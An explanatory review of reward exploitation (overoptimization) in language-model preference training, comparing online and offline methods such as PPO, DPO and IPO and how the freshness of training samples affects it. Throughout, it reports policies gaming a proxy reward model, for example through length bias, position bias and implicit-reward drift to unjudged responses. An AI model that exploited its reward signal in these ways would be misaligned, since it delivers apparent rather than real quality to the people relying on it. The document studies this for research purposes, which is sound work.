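# How the freshness of policy samples affects reward exploitation in preference training

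## What is reward exploitation, and what makes a training sample fresh or stale?

In preference training, developers adjust an already fluent language model towards the responses that people prefer. People cannot judge every response the model produces during training, so developers usually fit a second model to a limited set of human judgements and use its score, called the proxy reward, instead. Training that optimizes the proxy reward hard enough amplifies the errors in it, and the proxy reward keeps rising while the real quality of the responses levels off and then falls. Researchers call this reward exploitation, reward hacking or overoptimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

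Answer length is a simple example. Suppose human judges nearly always preferred the longer answer. A reward model fitted to their judgements will give longer answers higher scores, even at lengths no judge ever saw, and training against it will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants.

Training also needs responses, which can come from the current model, a copy a few updates old, a batch already used once, or a dataset collected months earlier. The age of these responses may affect how far training exploits the proxy.

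### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard pipeline has three phases, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before proposing a shortcut through them. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good responses. The resulting supervised model serves as the reference policy, written π_ref. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response y to a prompt x. A language model is such a rule.)

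In the second phase the supervised model produces pairs of responses to the same prompt, and labellers mark the one they prefer. A reward model r(x, y) then learns to predict the marks. Most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so a reward model has no natural zero. That becomes a nuisance as soon as anyone wants to compare two of them.

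The third phase trains the policy π, starting from π_ref, to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's own responses. The second term penalizes the policy's drift from the reference, with strength β. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in what the policy writes. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

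### A gold model in place of people

Measuring exploitation requires comparing the proxy's scores with true quality, but human labels are too expensive to collect at every checkpoint of every run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem with a synthetic set-up that most later experiments copy. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and the experimenters held back a tenth of these for validation. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The difference between a policy's proxy and gold scores is the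 proxy–gold gap, which they interpreted as a sign of how far the policy exploits the proxy.

They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy alone: it draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. For both they plotted gold reward against the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and found that two simple formulas fit:

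best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

These plots are KL–reward curves. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and how much data it was trained on (this β is not the penalty strength above). Both curves start at zero, rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). Overoptimization, in the strict sense, is optimisation past the peak, where every further step lowers true quality.

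Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that it still fitted. Their reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right near the origin, as they acknowledge, because its slope there is infinite. They also failed to find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. The gold curve therefore fits the data well over a middle range, but nobody derived it from first principles.

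The two constants have a plausible interpretation. Part of any proxy score is noise, and selecting for high scores partly selects for that noise, so gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward from the start. Gao and colleagues link this steady shortfall to α. Well-behaved noise alone would never make gold reward fall, but it does fall. They attribute most of the fall, and most of the β term, to the policy moving away from the responses the proxy was trained on. The results fit this explanation, since larger proxies had smaller β, and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less exploitation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

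Later work has both extended and revised the picture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in the role of gold reward. Its error there was half that of a quadratic in KL. More recently Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the attainable gain depends jointly on drift and data. Their answer is that it grows roughly as

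√( min{ log M, K } ),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence. While K is the smaller quantity, the gain grows like √K, which is Gao and colleagues' d. Once K passes log M, the data have no more to give and further drift only adds risk. The logarithm is harsh: going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The fit is excellent (R² of 97% to 99%, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion). But all the responses came from one fixed reference policy, and the optimisation consisted of best-of-n or of tilting that policy's probabilities towards high proxy scores. Nothing in the experiment varied the age of the samples.

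All studies of this type define true quality as the gold model's score, but the gold model is itself a learned model with its own errors. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people actually want, and that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people.

### What the horizontal axis measures

KL divergence has a direction, and the direction matters. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write out the version that preference training uses:

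KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E over y drawn from π of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

averaged over prompts. The expectation runs over responses from the trained policy. A policy therefore pays for writing things that were improbable under the reference. If it always gave one response to which the reference assigned a probability of one in a thousand, its divergence on that prompt would be log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). For best-of-n there is an exact expression, log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000.

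Experimenters can't sum over all the responses a trained policy could give, so they estimate the sum. They sample responses from the current policy, add up each response's token log-probabilities under each of the two models, and subtract to get its log-ratio. They then average the log-ratios. The log-ratio may be negative for a single response, but the average over many should not be. Training also uses the log-ratio to adjust the reward. In the usual implementation, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, each response's reward is r(x, y) minus β times its log-ratio.

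The divergence estimate needs fresh samples, because averaging the log-ratio over old responses gives a different quantity. In the extreme case, where the responses come from the reference policy itself, the average equals minus the divergence in the opposite direction, so it is zero or negative no matter how far the policy has moved.

Some experimenters replace KL with a measure that is easier to compute. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the reference model's perplexity on the trained policy's responses, which measures how improbable those responses are under the reference model. This covers only the reference model's half of the log-ratio. If a policy narrowed to a few responses that were already probable, its KL would rise a good deal but the perplexity would hardly change. "KL" figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if they measure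 the same quantity.

### Four objectives

Most of the experiments use one of four training objectives, and each makes different assumptions about where its responses came from.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the classic choice for the reinforcement-learning phase. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to take several gradient steps on each batch of samples, where older methods took one. The algorithm freezes a copy of the policy, π_old, which generates the batch. For each action (in a language model, usually a token) it computes the ratio

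ρ = π(action) / π_old(action)

and an advantage A, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. It then maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

with ε typically 0.2. At the first step on a new batch the policy still equals π_old, every ratio is 1, and the clip has no effect. As further steps raise the probability of a good action, the ratio climbs, and beyond 1.2 the objective offers no reward for raising it more. For a bad action the incentive stops at 0.8. The minimum makes the limit one-sided: when the policy has moved the wrong way, the full penalty still applies.

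Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring each variant so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The clipped version with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version with neither clip nor penalty averaged −0.39, worse than random, largely because of one task. These were small control problems, very different from language tasks, but they show that reusing samples can harm a policy when nothing limits how far it moves. The clip limits movement away from π_old, which is a recent policy, whereas the KL penalty limits movement away from π_ref, which never changes. Over a long run, small clipped steps can therefore add up and carry a policy very far from its reference.

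Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact about the penalised objective: its optimum multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. Turn that around and the reward becomes

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Two responses to the same prompt share the last term, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly on recorded comparisons, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the other:

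−log σ( β log[ π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ] − β log[ π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ] ).

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward. The policy serves as its own reward model, and training doesn't require generating samples. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order get the most weight in the update.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found a weakness in this. Suppose the data record y_w as beating y_l every time, which is bound to happen when each pair has a single label. Bradley–Terry can match a certainty only with an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal policy gives y_l a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The penalty has stopped working. Their alternative, identity preference optimization or IPO, asks for a finite margin:

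( log[ π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ] − log[ π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ] − 1/(2τ) )².

Here τ is the strength of regularisation. A larger τ sets a smaller target margin and keeps the policy closer to its reference. Suppose there are two possible responses, the reference is uniform, and one response is always preferred. The preferred response then gets a probability of 62% at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1, while DPO would give it 100% in both cases.

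*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an important comparison of sampling regimes, gives the target margin as β/2 and describes a larger β as stronger regularisation. Both cannot be right, because a larger target pushes the policy further from its reference. The original derivation gives the margin as 1/(2τ), and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) restates it in the same form, so that is the version to use.

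DPO and IPO began as offline methods, which train on responses from a dataset fixed in advance. Online DPO keeps the same loss but generates the responses during training. At each step, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the pair goes into the DPO loss as though a labeller had ranked it. IPO can go online in the same way. Because the loss stays the same, online and offline training can be compared unusually cleanly. In Tang and colleagues' design, the two versions share their prompts, loss and set of hyper-parameters, but differ in the distribution from which responses are drawn. The reward model is trained on the same comparisons as the offline policy, so the online policy receives no new human information, and if it does better, something about the sampling must be the reason.

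### Two ages that are easy to confuse

Preference training uses two sets of responses, which can differ in age, and people use "fresh data" to describe either one. The reward model is trained on responses that labellers have compared. The policy is then updated on the other set.

The policy samples and the reward model's comparisons can differ greatly in age. In the standard pipeline with PPO, the policy trains on responses it wrote seconds ago, while the reward model still relies on comparisons from before the run began. Each update makes the policy's responses less like the ones the labellers saw. If Gao and colleagues are right about why the curve falls, this growing difference causes much of the decline, and perfectly fresh policy samples do nothing to reduce it. The reward model may even be least reliable on those samples. Fixing an ageing reward model requires collecting new comparisons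 on the policy's recent output and retraining it. In offline DPO, by contrast, a single dataset serves both purposes, so the two ages are the same.

The staleness of a policy sample is the number of policy updates between generating the response and training on it. A sample is on-policy if its staleness is zero and off-policy otherwise. Online training uses responses generated during the run by the current policy or a recent copy of it, so training can be both online and off-policy. The regimes below differ only in the staleness of their policy samples, and the reward model's comparisons could be old or new in any of them.

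| Regime | Where the responses come from | Staleness, in updates | Gradient steps per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully on-policy | The current policy writes one mini-batch at a time | 0 | 1 |
| Sample reuse | The current policy writes a mini-batch, and training takes T steps on it | 0 to T − 1 | T |
| One-step asynchronous | The policy of one update ago, writing while training runs on other chips | 1 | 1 |
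| Large generated batches | One frozen policy writes N mini-batches, and training works through them in turn | 0 to N − 1 | 1 |
| Offline | A dataset fixed before training | Rises with every update, without limit | One per pass over the data |

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested every online row of this table, varying N from 1 to 64 in runs of 256 updates. At N = 64, the policy wrote fresh responses only four times per run, and the last mini-batch of each round was 63 updates old. Asynchronous training is designed for speed. Generating text and computing gradients suit different software, and running them at the same time on separate chips leaves less hardware idle, but it makes the samples slightly old.

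The number of updates since a sample was written is only a rough measure of its staleness. Sixty updates with a tiny learning rate may change a policy less than two large ones, and presumably what matters is how differently the current policy would write. For an offline dataset written by the reference policy, the count is the number of updates so far. If people or another model wrote the dataset, there is no such count, because the data were never on-policy.

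### More exploitation, compared with what?

The claim that a run with stale samples exploits the proxy more than a run with fresh ones could mean three things. The stale run could have less gold reward at the same KL divergence, at the same proxy reward, or after the same number of training steps. One of these can be true while another is false.

Comparing runs after the same number of training steps is the easiest method and the most misleading, because a difference in speed can look like a difference in resistance to exploitation. Suppose two runs follow the same curve at different speeds, and the curve is given by the reinforcement-learning formula with made-up constants α = 1 and β = 0.4. Gold reward then peaks at 1.79, at a KL of about 20 nats. Halfway through training, the fast run has reached this peak while the slow run is at 4 nats with a gold reward of 1.45, so the fast run looks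 better. By the end, the fast run is at 64 nats and its gold reward has fallen to 1.35, while the slow run has just reached the peak, so the slow run looks more resistant to exploitation.

Noukhovitch and colleagues observed this when they trained with PPO on increasingly large generated batches. At the same training step, runs with staler samples had lower gold win rates. Plotted against drift (by their perplexity measure), however, win rates from all the runs followed roughly the same curve. Staleness had slowed the policy's progress along the trade-off between win rate and drift without changing the trade-off itself.

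Comparing policies at equal proxy reward measures how far each policy's gold reward falls short of the same proxy score. This is perhaps the most natural reading of "exploitation", since it compares policies that look equally good to the developer. It can also contradict the comparison at equal KL. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to degrade it, so the two methods look very different when plotted against KL. They look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning shows a wider proxy–gold gap at first and then reaches a higher peak gold reward. This comparison needs a common proxy, but an offline DPO run has only its implicit reward, which has its own scale. To compare an offline policy with an online one, an experimenter has to train a reward model on the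 same preference comparisons and use it to score both.

The remaining option is to compare policies at equal KL, which Tang and colleagues adopt as a common budget for online and offline training. This requires no proxy, and it doesn't make a method look safe just because it trains slowly. But Gao and colleagues, who introduced the plot, warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across different algorithms. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, which adds KL, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. If switching from fresh samples to a fixed dataset counts as a change of algorithm in this sense, even with the same loss, then a gap between two curves at equal KL may reflect drift unrelated to reward as much as exploitation of the proxy, and we can't distinguish the two from the plot alone.

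## Does sampling from the current policy give more true quality for the same drift?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that interacts with its environment has an advantage over one trained only on recorded data, because it observes the true reward for its own actions. Online preference training lacks this advantage, because the proxy's labels add no human information to the offline dataset. If the quality of the reward signal is what limits training, as Gao and colleagues' curves suggest, fresh samples might add very little.

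Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared online and offline training, and reported in 2024 that online training reaches a higher gold win rate at the same KL divergence.

### One loss, two sources of responses

The experiment used four public preference datasets: OpenAI's summarization comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and side-by-side votes on chatbot answers from Chat Arena. For each task, Tang and colleagues trained a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters on the original human labels, then used it to relabel every pair. The policy and the proxy each had 770 million parameters. All the models were T5 models, an older family of language models from Google.

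Before any preference training, they fine-tuned the policy on every response in all four datasets, both preferred and rejected. The reference policy therefore produced responses similar to those in the datasets, so the offline data started out close to on-policy. This is close to the best starting point for an offline method.

The offline arm then ran IPO on the relabelled pairs. The online arm used the same pairs to fit the proxy, then ran IPO on fresh pairs that the proxy ranked.

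True quality here is each checkpoint's win rate against a fixed opponent, as judged by the gold model on 2,048 prompts. The opponent was trained online against the gold model, so it had information that neither arm could use. With that many prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about one percentage point, not counting variation between training runs. All the prompts came from the training split, so the results don't show how either arm handles new ones.

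To estimate the KL divergence, Tang and colleagues sampled one response from the trained policy for each of 256 prompts. At every token, they computed the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, and summed these over the response. This should be less noisy than averaging the log-ratios of whole responses, because it accounts for every token the policy could have written at each point.

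At a given KL, the online policies generally won more often than the offline ones, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger on summarization and helpfulness, while the two peaks were closer together on Chat Arena and harmlessness. Fresh samples did not prevent overoptimization, since both online and offline win rates rose with KL and then fell on every dataset. Tang and colleagues present these results as scatter plots and call the gap statistically significant, but describe no test.

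### What else differed between the arms

Tang and colleagues did not tune the two arms equally. They ran the online arm with a single setting of 4,000 steps, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.1. For the offline arm, they pooled runs with three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths, the longer being 20,000 steps.

The offline points come from a sweep over many settings, while the online points come from one. Comparing the average heights of the two clouds of points would be unfair to offline training, because a sweep includes poor settings. Offline training still had lower peaks, even though comparing the clouds' upper edges favors it by taking the best of many attempts against a single online one. The online setting came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on summarization, one of the two tasks with the larger gap. But Tang and colleagues did no tuning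 for helpfulness, where the gap was also large, so tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The proxy is a bigger problem because only the online arm uses a separate preference model to label responses, so the two arms differ in more than the freshness of their samples. The separate model reads both responses together, so it may learn preferences more easily than a policy that must express them through its own probabilities. If so, part of the online arm's advantage comes from having a good labeller and would remain even if the labelled responses were old.

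However, the offline arm had more accurate labels. The gold model labelled its pairs, whereas the proxies that labelled the online pairs reached only about 70% to 90% accuracy even on their training data. The offline arm also reused its pairs, while the online arm trained on 128,000 newly written ones in 4,000 steps of 32. An offline run of 20,000 steps used 640,000 pairs, but the figures that Tang and colleagues give for supervised fine-tuning imply that the four datasets together hold fewer than 200,000 examples, so the run must have gone over its dataset at least three times.

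An additional arm, in which a policy trains on pairs written by the reference policy and labelled by the proxy, could have separated the effect of the labeller from that of the samples' freshness. Tang and colleagues ran a similar test when they replayed the online run's proxy-labelled pairs in shuffled order. On most of the datasets, the replayed pairs did little better than the original offline data, which suggests that the labeller alone doesn't explain the gap.

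One detail from their appendix points the other way. The proxy slightly favored one of the two positions in which a response could appear, even though training had randomized the order. Online training easily exploited this bias when Tang and colleagues used the proxy's raw predictions, so they fixed it by querying the proxy with the responses in both orders and comparing the two predictions. The published curves therefore show online training against a proxy with one known flaw already corrected. The offline arm never queried the proxy, so it could not have exploited that flaw.

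The plots show gold win rate against KL but omit proxy reward, so they don't measure the proxy–gold gap. Online training gained more gold win rate per nat of drift in this experiment, but given Gao and colleagues' warning about comparing algorithms by KL, it remains unclear how much of the difference was due to exploitation.

Finally, the result may depend on the loss. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) notes that much of the evidence for online training comes from tests of DPO and similar methods. It proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that if a loss from a broad family including DPO and IPO improves the policy on prompts where the reference is poor, it must also make the policy worse on prompts where the reference is already ideal. An offline loss without this defect might do as well as online training. The paper tested such a loss on an 8-billion-parameter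 Llama model using AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a GPT-4 model compares answers with a baseline's. The loss had a length-controlled win rate of 20.3%, against 16.7% for DPO, but the paper did not compare it with online training.

Tang and colleagues' own data partly answer this objection. They repeated the comparison with a much simpler loss that trains the policy to imitate the winning response in each pair. This loss is outside the family that Hu and colleagues criticize. Online training kept its lead on two of three datasets. On Chat Arena, the two methods performed about equally, with offline training perhaps slightly ahead at high KL. In the original comparison, the gap narrowed slowly as the policy grew to 3 and then 11 billion parameters, although the proxy stayed at 770 million.

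### Making old pairs count as fresh ones

A more recent experiment keeps the gold model and the KL axis but approaches the question indirectly. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, train on a fixed dataset but reweight its pairs to look like samples from the current policy. They multiply each pair's DPO loss by

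[ π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ] · [ π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ].

The weighting makes a pair count for more if the current policy has become more likely to write it, and for almost nothing if the policy has nearly stopped writing it. If the reference and the trained policy can produce the same set of responses, the weighted average equals the online DPO loss. But the weights can become very large, and then a few pairs dominate the training. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weights, and got their best win rate with a cap of about 2.7.

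They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a gold reward model that labelled the pairs. With weak regularization (β = 0.01), the gold win rate of most other offline methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then fell as KL kept rising. The reweighted policy stopped drifting at a KL of about 30 nats, and its win rate did not fall. With β = 0.1, it drifted further than the other methods and won more often.

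This measures overoptimization directly, and it suggests that training gains more true quality for the same KL when it concentrates on what the current policy would write. But there was no online arm, and some of the benefit may come from training less. The cap is so low that no pair can count for much more than its original weight, while many can shrink towards zero. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio fell during training, so the policy learned from fewer and fewer pairs, and they compare the effect to early stopping. A developer could get that part of the benefit from ordinary DPO by stopping sooner.

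### Larger models and independent judges

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran a comparison that avoids the problem of the separate labeller. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. In every arm, the same off-the-shelf reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored a set of responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. The starting model wrote the responses for the offline arm, and the current policy wrote them for the online arm. Both arms used the same loss, β and learning rate.

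They also trained a policy online with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples several responses to a prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average reward. Two GPT-4 models that had not supplied rewards during training then judged the final policies on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark.

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o |
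|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

On a model about ten times the size of Tang and colleagues' standard policy, online DPO beat offline DPO by 12 to 30 points, depending on the benchmark and the judge. Refreshing the generating model only every 5 or 10 updates gave similar scores on most measures.

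However, these are gaps in final quality, and Lanchantin and colleagues do not report KL. Using the same β and learning rate for both arms doesn't ensure that they drift equally far, so the online policy may simply have moved further along the same curve of quality against KL. They also chose the checkpoint from each run with the highest length-corrected reward-model score. This is sensible, but it leaves out the later part of the run, where any overoptimization would be easiest to see.

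Repetition may matter here too. Training ran for 1,500 steps with 32 prompts per step, or 48 passes over the 1,000 prompts. In the online arm, the policy generated new responses on every pass. If the offline arm used a single set of responses generated in advance, as the description of offline DPO suggests, it could have trained on each pair up to 48 times.

The online runs did show signs of exploitation. Responses grew longer, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model's bias towards length, so they corrected the scores when choosing checkpoints. Online training on chat also lowered the model's accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, from 47.4% to 35.0%. They give no matching figure for the offline policy, so it isn't clear whether fresh samples made the drop worse or whether any training against this reward model would have caused it.

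Their mathematics experiments give a further reason not to treat a quality gap as a difference in exploitation. There a program checked each final answer against the known solution, so the policy had no learned preference model to exploit. Online DPO still reached 58.7% on Math500, compared with 53.7% for offline DPO. Fresh samples must therefore help in some way that has nothing to do with errors in a preference model, and the same benefit presumably contributes to the chat results. (The online DPO runs on mathematics also updated the reference policy along the way, which the offline run did not. GRPO kept its reference fixed and still reached 58.1%, so this probably explains little.)

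Even in mathematics, online training does not always do better. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares training methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, online reinforcement learning solved 32.5% of the problems, slightly fewer than the best offline methods, at 46 times the cost. With 1.5 billion parameters it solved 58.0%, ahead of supervised fine-tuning at 54.4% and ordinary DPO at 49.8%. The proposed explanation is that only the larger model writes enough correct solutions to learn usefully from its own samples. Again the outcome is accuracy on a checkable task, so the comparison does not measure how far either method exploits a preference model.

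*CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference tuning across languages, reports the opposite result for preference training itself. In a side experiment, offline and online DPO both used Skywork, an off-the-shelf reward model. The offline run rose to about 0.6 above the baseline within 200 steps and stayed there. The online run stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout and was much noisier. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the online policy moves towards whatever the reward model overrates, and the same reward model then scores the results. Offline training uses the reward model only to build the dataset, before the policy has started to move.

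This mechanism is plausible, and it would mean that fresh samples cause exploitation rather than protect against it. But the curves alone don't establish the mechanism, because flat, noisy progress over training steps could equally mean that the online run had a badly chosen learning rate and learned very little.

Using an external reward model is also not enough to reverse the result, because Lanchantin and colleagues used one and online DPO still won easily. The result may depend mainly on how accurate the reward model remains on the responses the policy learns to write. Tang and colleagues' proxy started with an advantage because it had learned from pairs that closely resembled the reference policy's output. If accuracy decides the result, the benefit of fresh samples should shrink, and eventually reverse, as the reward model gets worse. One could test this by training online and offline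 policies against several reward models of different quality, with the same labeller in both arms, and recording proxy reward, gold reward and KL at every checkpoint.

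## How can a policy trained on a fixed dataset exploit a reward it never queries?

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to reward models scoring unfamiliar responses. In offline DPO, the policy generates no responses during training, and there is no separate reward model. We might therefore expect the policy to stop improving once it has learned what it can from the dataset, but not to get worse.

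### The same curve without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that it does get worse. The experimenters took three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and trained them for one pass over 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used three losses, all of which depend on the same margin:

m = β log( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ).

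The margin m is the amount by which the implicit reward favors the preferred response. DPO minimizes −log σ(m), which keeps falling as m grows. IPO minimizes (m − 1)², so it penalizes margins above 1 as much as margins equally far below it. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) minimizes max(0, 1 − m), which is zero for any margin above 1. The experiments used seven values of β for each loss and model size. GPT-4 then compared each policy's summaries with the dataset's on 256 held-out prompts, and the policy's win rate served as its gold reward.

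With all three losses, win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. With a small β, which allows a large KL divergence, the 6.9-billion-parameter model did best about a quarter of the way through its pass over the data, while its KL divergence kept rising. By then it had seen roughly 23,000 comparisons, each only once, so memorizing repeated pairs can't explain the decline.

A win rate from 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so single points on these curves mean little. But the hump appeared with every loss, and again with a Gemma model on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. Humans had labelled the training pairs, so some of the fall might come from GPT-4 disagreeing with the labellers. That disagreement probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when the gold model itself had labelled the pairs.

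Smaller models did worse, and the 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately. IPO ended at lower KL than the other losses for the same β and overoptimized less, and with 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. SLiC behaved much like DPO, even though its loss, like IPO's, stops rewarding larger margins at 1. IPO may do better because its loss penalizes margins above 1, while SLiC's does not.

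These win rates follow a curve that bends downward when plotted against d, the square root of KL, but the data aren't enough to tell which formula the curve follows. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted better than a quadratic in KL, but about as well as a quadratic in d, which is the form of their best-of-n formula. The fit therefore doesn't show that offline training follows the same law as reinforcement learning.

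A developer would have trouble spotting the peak from ordinary training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, win rate had little or no relationship to the accuracy of the implicit reward, the share of comparisons it ranks correctly. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss was no better a guide to win rate.

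In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in newer models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped, and the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one. Accuracy and validation loss both measure how the policy ranks responses in the dataset, but its quality depends on the responses it writes.

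### A loss that depends only on differences

The margin m compares two recorded responses. If training divides the probability of both by ten, the two log-ratios fall by the same amount and the loss does not change. Since probabilities must sum to one, the removed probability must go to other responses, and the loss does not depend on which ones.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* illustrates this with one prompt and three possible responses. The dataset contains two contradictory comparisons: one labeller preferred y₁ to y₂, and another preferred y₂ to y₁. Nobody has judged y₃. Suppose the reference policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Because it weights y₁ and y₂ equally, its probabilities cancel from the margin, and the DPO loss over the two comparisons is

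−log σ( β log(p₁/p₂) ) − log σ( β log(p₂/p₁) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the trained policy's probabilities. The minimum is at p₁ = p₂, where both terms equal log 2. The loss does not contain p₃ at all.

| Policy (y₁, y₂, y₃) | DPO loss | KL from the reference, in nats | Implicit reward of y₃ minus that of y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the reference | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.39 | 0.22 | −∞ |
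| (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | 1.39 | 1.48 | 5.3β |

All three policies are optimal. The same is true of (ε, ε, 1 − 2ε) for any ε above zero, however small, so a policy can put almost all its probability on y₃ without raising the loss. (The paper gives the endpoint as (0, 0, 1). Strictly, the log-ratios of y₁ and y₂ are undefined there, but the loss is the same all the way to the limit.)

The last column shows that the policy in the bottom row encodes a high reward for y₃ and acts on it, although no comparison supports that reward. In reinforcement learning, a reward model would have to give y₃ a high score before the policy could exploit it. Here the reward and the policy are the same object, so any accidental rise in the probability of y₃ also raises its implicit reward.

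The contradictory labels give DPO a finite minimum, which makes the arithmetic easy, but the result doesn't depend on them. IPO sets a finite target even with a single consistent comparison. If that target requires y₁ to be four times as probable as y₂, the distributions (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.08, 0.02, 0.9) both meet it exactly.

In a real dataset, each comparison constrains one difference, so 92,000 comparisons constrain at most 92,000 differences. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10²³⁵ different 50-token summaries, and the dataset leaves the probabilities of nearly all these summaries undetermined.

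### From what the loss allows to what training does

The example shows only that the loss allows probability to move to unseen responses. Whether it moves there in practice depends on the model and the optimizer. Hu and colleagues point out one reason for the policy to start moving. Every margin is zero at the reference policy, whatever the labels, and for almost any real set of preferences both DPO and IPO can lower the loss by moving away from the reference policy.

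The paper with the three-response example also tracks where the probability goes in a toy problem small enough to follow every outcome. A small recurrent network makes three choices in a row from three options, which allows 27 sequences. The network was fine-tuned on three demonstrations, then trained on a single comparison between two sequences. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, a large share of the probability moved to sequences outside the comparison, often concentrating on a few of them, and the preferred sequence could become less likely. Results varied considerably between runs, and some DPO runs kept most of the probability on the preferred sequence. Using only one comparison is a deliberately extreme shortage of data, so the experiment demonstrates the effect but gives little indication of its usual size.

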